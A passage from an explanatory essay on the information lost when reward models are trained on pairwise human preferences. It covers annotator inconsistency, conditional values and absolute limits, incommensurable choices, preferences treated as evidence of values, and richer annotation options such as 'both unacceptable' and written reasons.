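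Unstable answers don't necessarily cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. But it would also remove a disproportionate number of lenient people, some of whom may hold firm views on most topics. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains unknown whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

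Consistency isn't a complete test of a preference, because two annotators can both pass it when one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Answers that vary can also contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses the blunt reply in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

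### Conditions, limits and reasons

Even a firm preference may be part of a more complicated view. Before their conversations, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 of these answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* and found several things in them that a choice between two replies can't express.

A single preference may not reveal the conditions attached to a person's values. A participant wanted no aggressive or abusive language "unless expressly requested". This person might reject insults in a reply to a request for advice but choose them in a scene for a play. A reward model could learn the condition from enough examples of both kinds. But if all the examples involve advice, it may learn that insults are always bad.

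A person's values can include absolute limits. One participant wrote that AI should never recommend anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal". Suppose a reward model has learned to take 3 points off a reply for illegal advice and add 4 points for a very useful one. A very useful reply that gives illegal advice gains a point overall, so the limit is no longer absolute. Adding a separate score for broken rules, as DeepMind did with Sparrow, doesn't fully solve this if training uses the sum of the two scores.

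A preference can be misread without the reason behind it. One participant had wanted to practise coming out to a transphobic parent and was frustrated when a chatbot refused to play the parent. In a comparison, this person would presumably have chosen a hostile reply in the parent's voice over a refusal. Someone who saw only the choice could take it as approval of transphobic language.

The question asked participants to mention unwanted behaviour and differences between contexts, so the answers don't show how often people would think of these unprompted. The answers averaged only 40 words, and the participants were all English-speaking crowd workers.

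People's choices can also differ from what they write. Truthfulness was the most popular request, made by 49% of participants. Yet Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found two in which the user had picked the reply with the most factual errors. These users may well care about truth but not have noticed the errors. A reward model trained on their choices would still learn to favour the features of a less accurate reply.

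### When neither reply is better

A person can think carefully about two replies and still find neither better. Suppose a history student asks for a translation of a racist speech. Reply A keeps the slurs, and reply B replaces them with milder words. Ben thinks A is more faithful and B is easier on readers, but can't say either is better overall.

This could mean that he considers them equally good. Wang describes a way to check, which philosophers call the *small improvement test*. Let A+ be the same as A with a useful note about the speech's date. Ben prefers A+ to A. If A and B were exactly equal, he would also have to prefer A+ to B:

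A = B and A+ > A, so A+ > B

If Ben can't choose between A and B, and still can't choose between B and A+, a slightly better version of A, then A and B were not equal. Options like these are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

A reward model can't represent this relation, because it assigns scores, and two scores are either equal or one is higher. If it scores both A and B at 2 and A+ at 2.1, it has to rank A+ above B.

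A forced choice doesn't record how a person arrived at it, so that information is missing before training begins. Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Someone who chooses Lisbon may have preferred it from the start, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon after more thought. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases. If many people like Ben pick at random between translations A and B, the votes will split about evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model will score the two as equally good.

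It hardly matters if someone picks a holiday at random. For the translation, a good assistant might explain the difference and let the student decide, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for hard choices. A model that has learned only which reply scores higher cannot recognise that the translation is a hard choice.

Some philosophers think that one option is always better or the two are equal, and that choices are hard only because we don't know which is true. Wang disagrees, but even if these philosophers are right, a forced choice hides Ben's uncertainty.

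### Are preferences the goal or only evidence?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should use preferences as evidence of people's values and norms, and stop treating them as what an AI system should satisfy. They argue that people form preferences by first judging the options by separate standards, such as honesty and kindness. People then weigh these judgements against each other, if they can, and choose. The weights depend on the situation, so a preference from one context may not apply in another.

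An AI system also shouldn't satisfy every preference. If most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic stereotype, they may prefer the reply that contains it. If the goal is to satisfy preferences, that reply has to count as a success, whereas someone who treats preferences as evidence can say that the annotators missed something.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead aim for standards that suit a system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate them. They think much existing training already works this way, whatever developers call it. An annotator who says which reply is less harmful is applying a standard rather than reporting which reply they would enjoy. This description fits comparisons of a specific attribute more closely than open questions about which reply is "better".

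The strongest reply is that standards also have to be interpreted, and somebody has to choose them. "Be honest but kind" doesn't determine what to tell the poet. Even truthfulness, the most popular value in PRISM, meant different things to different people. Some wanted cited sources, some expert consensus, some all sides of an issue, and some unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. To find out which meaning people have in mind, a developer would probably have to ask them which of several examples is best, which is a preference comparison. Wang adds that standards can conflict and produce hard choices of their own.

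People may also disagree about the standards. About 11% of the PRISM participants mentioned restrictions on what AI may say. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% objected and the rest had mixed feelings. If nobody can settle such a dispute, the company that trains the model may end up deciding, whereas preference data at least come from more people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three answers to this. They expect people to agree on a limited set of rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where a system affects only its user, people who disagree can use different systems. Where people have not actually agreed, developers could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. The second answer does not help a platform that has to show everyone the same comments, and the third still requires somebody to decide what people would have agreed to.

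Written standards need interpretation, so they can't replace preferences. But that doesn't make preferences the goal, since examples can help people interpret a standard without replacing it. Deciding who can overrule a preference is harder. If Ana's choice is only evidence, a developer can discount it because she missed a factual error, but also because her view is inconvenient. To prevent the second, the developer would have to give reasons that Ana could examine and dispute.

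### What richer answers would recover

Developers can make some of the missing information visible by asking for more than a choice:

| Addition | What it can show | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "About equal" | The person has no clear preference | Whether they are indifferent, unsure or facing a hard choice |
| "Both unacceptable" | The winner would only have been the less bad reply | What is wrong with each reply |
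| A written reason | Conditions, limits and the values involved | Influences the person doesn't notice or mention |
| A separate question for each value | Which reply does better on each value | Values that aren't on the list |

The first two take almost no extra time, and LMArena already offers similar options. A developer could also add "these can't be ranked", but Wang doubts that this would work at scale, because few people can reliably tell a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty. The developer could instead slightly improve one reply and ask again. If the person now prefers the improved reply, the two were probably about equal. If the person still can't choose, they may be facing a hard choice, although uncertainty could have the same effect.

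A "both unacceptable" option is especially useful for offensive content. If Chloe thinks one reply about the poem is cruel and the other is a lie, the option lets her reject both, whereas a forced choice would make one of them a good example for training.

Written reasons can reveal much more but are harder to use. When two researchers independently sorted a sample of the PRISM answers by the values they expressed, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). People may also be unaware of their reasons. The lawyers who favoured longer documents, for example, would probably not have given length as a reason.

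Re³Culture adds structure to written answers by asking participants to choose and rank the values that matter in a situation, write the reply they would want, and list what a reply should avoid. A language model judged that 95.3% of the written replies fitted the chosen values. When the researchers swapped the two highest-ranked values, the figure fell to 84.5%. The order therefore mattered somewhat, but most replies fitted either order, so a ranking of values doesn't determine what a person would want the chatbot to say.

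A developer could ask Ana separately which reply about the poem is more honest, which is kinder and which is better overall. If she says the blunt reply is more honest and better overall, but the other is kinder, then honesty probably mattered more to her here than kindness. The clinical study did something similar with its ratings. However, the developer has to decide which values to ask about, which brings back some of the influence that simple choices were supposed to avoid. Letting people add their own values would reduce that influence.

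Asking all these questions about every pair would be expensive, but a developer could ask them about a small random sample. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest repeating only a few items, which can still give some idea of how stable people's answers are.
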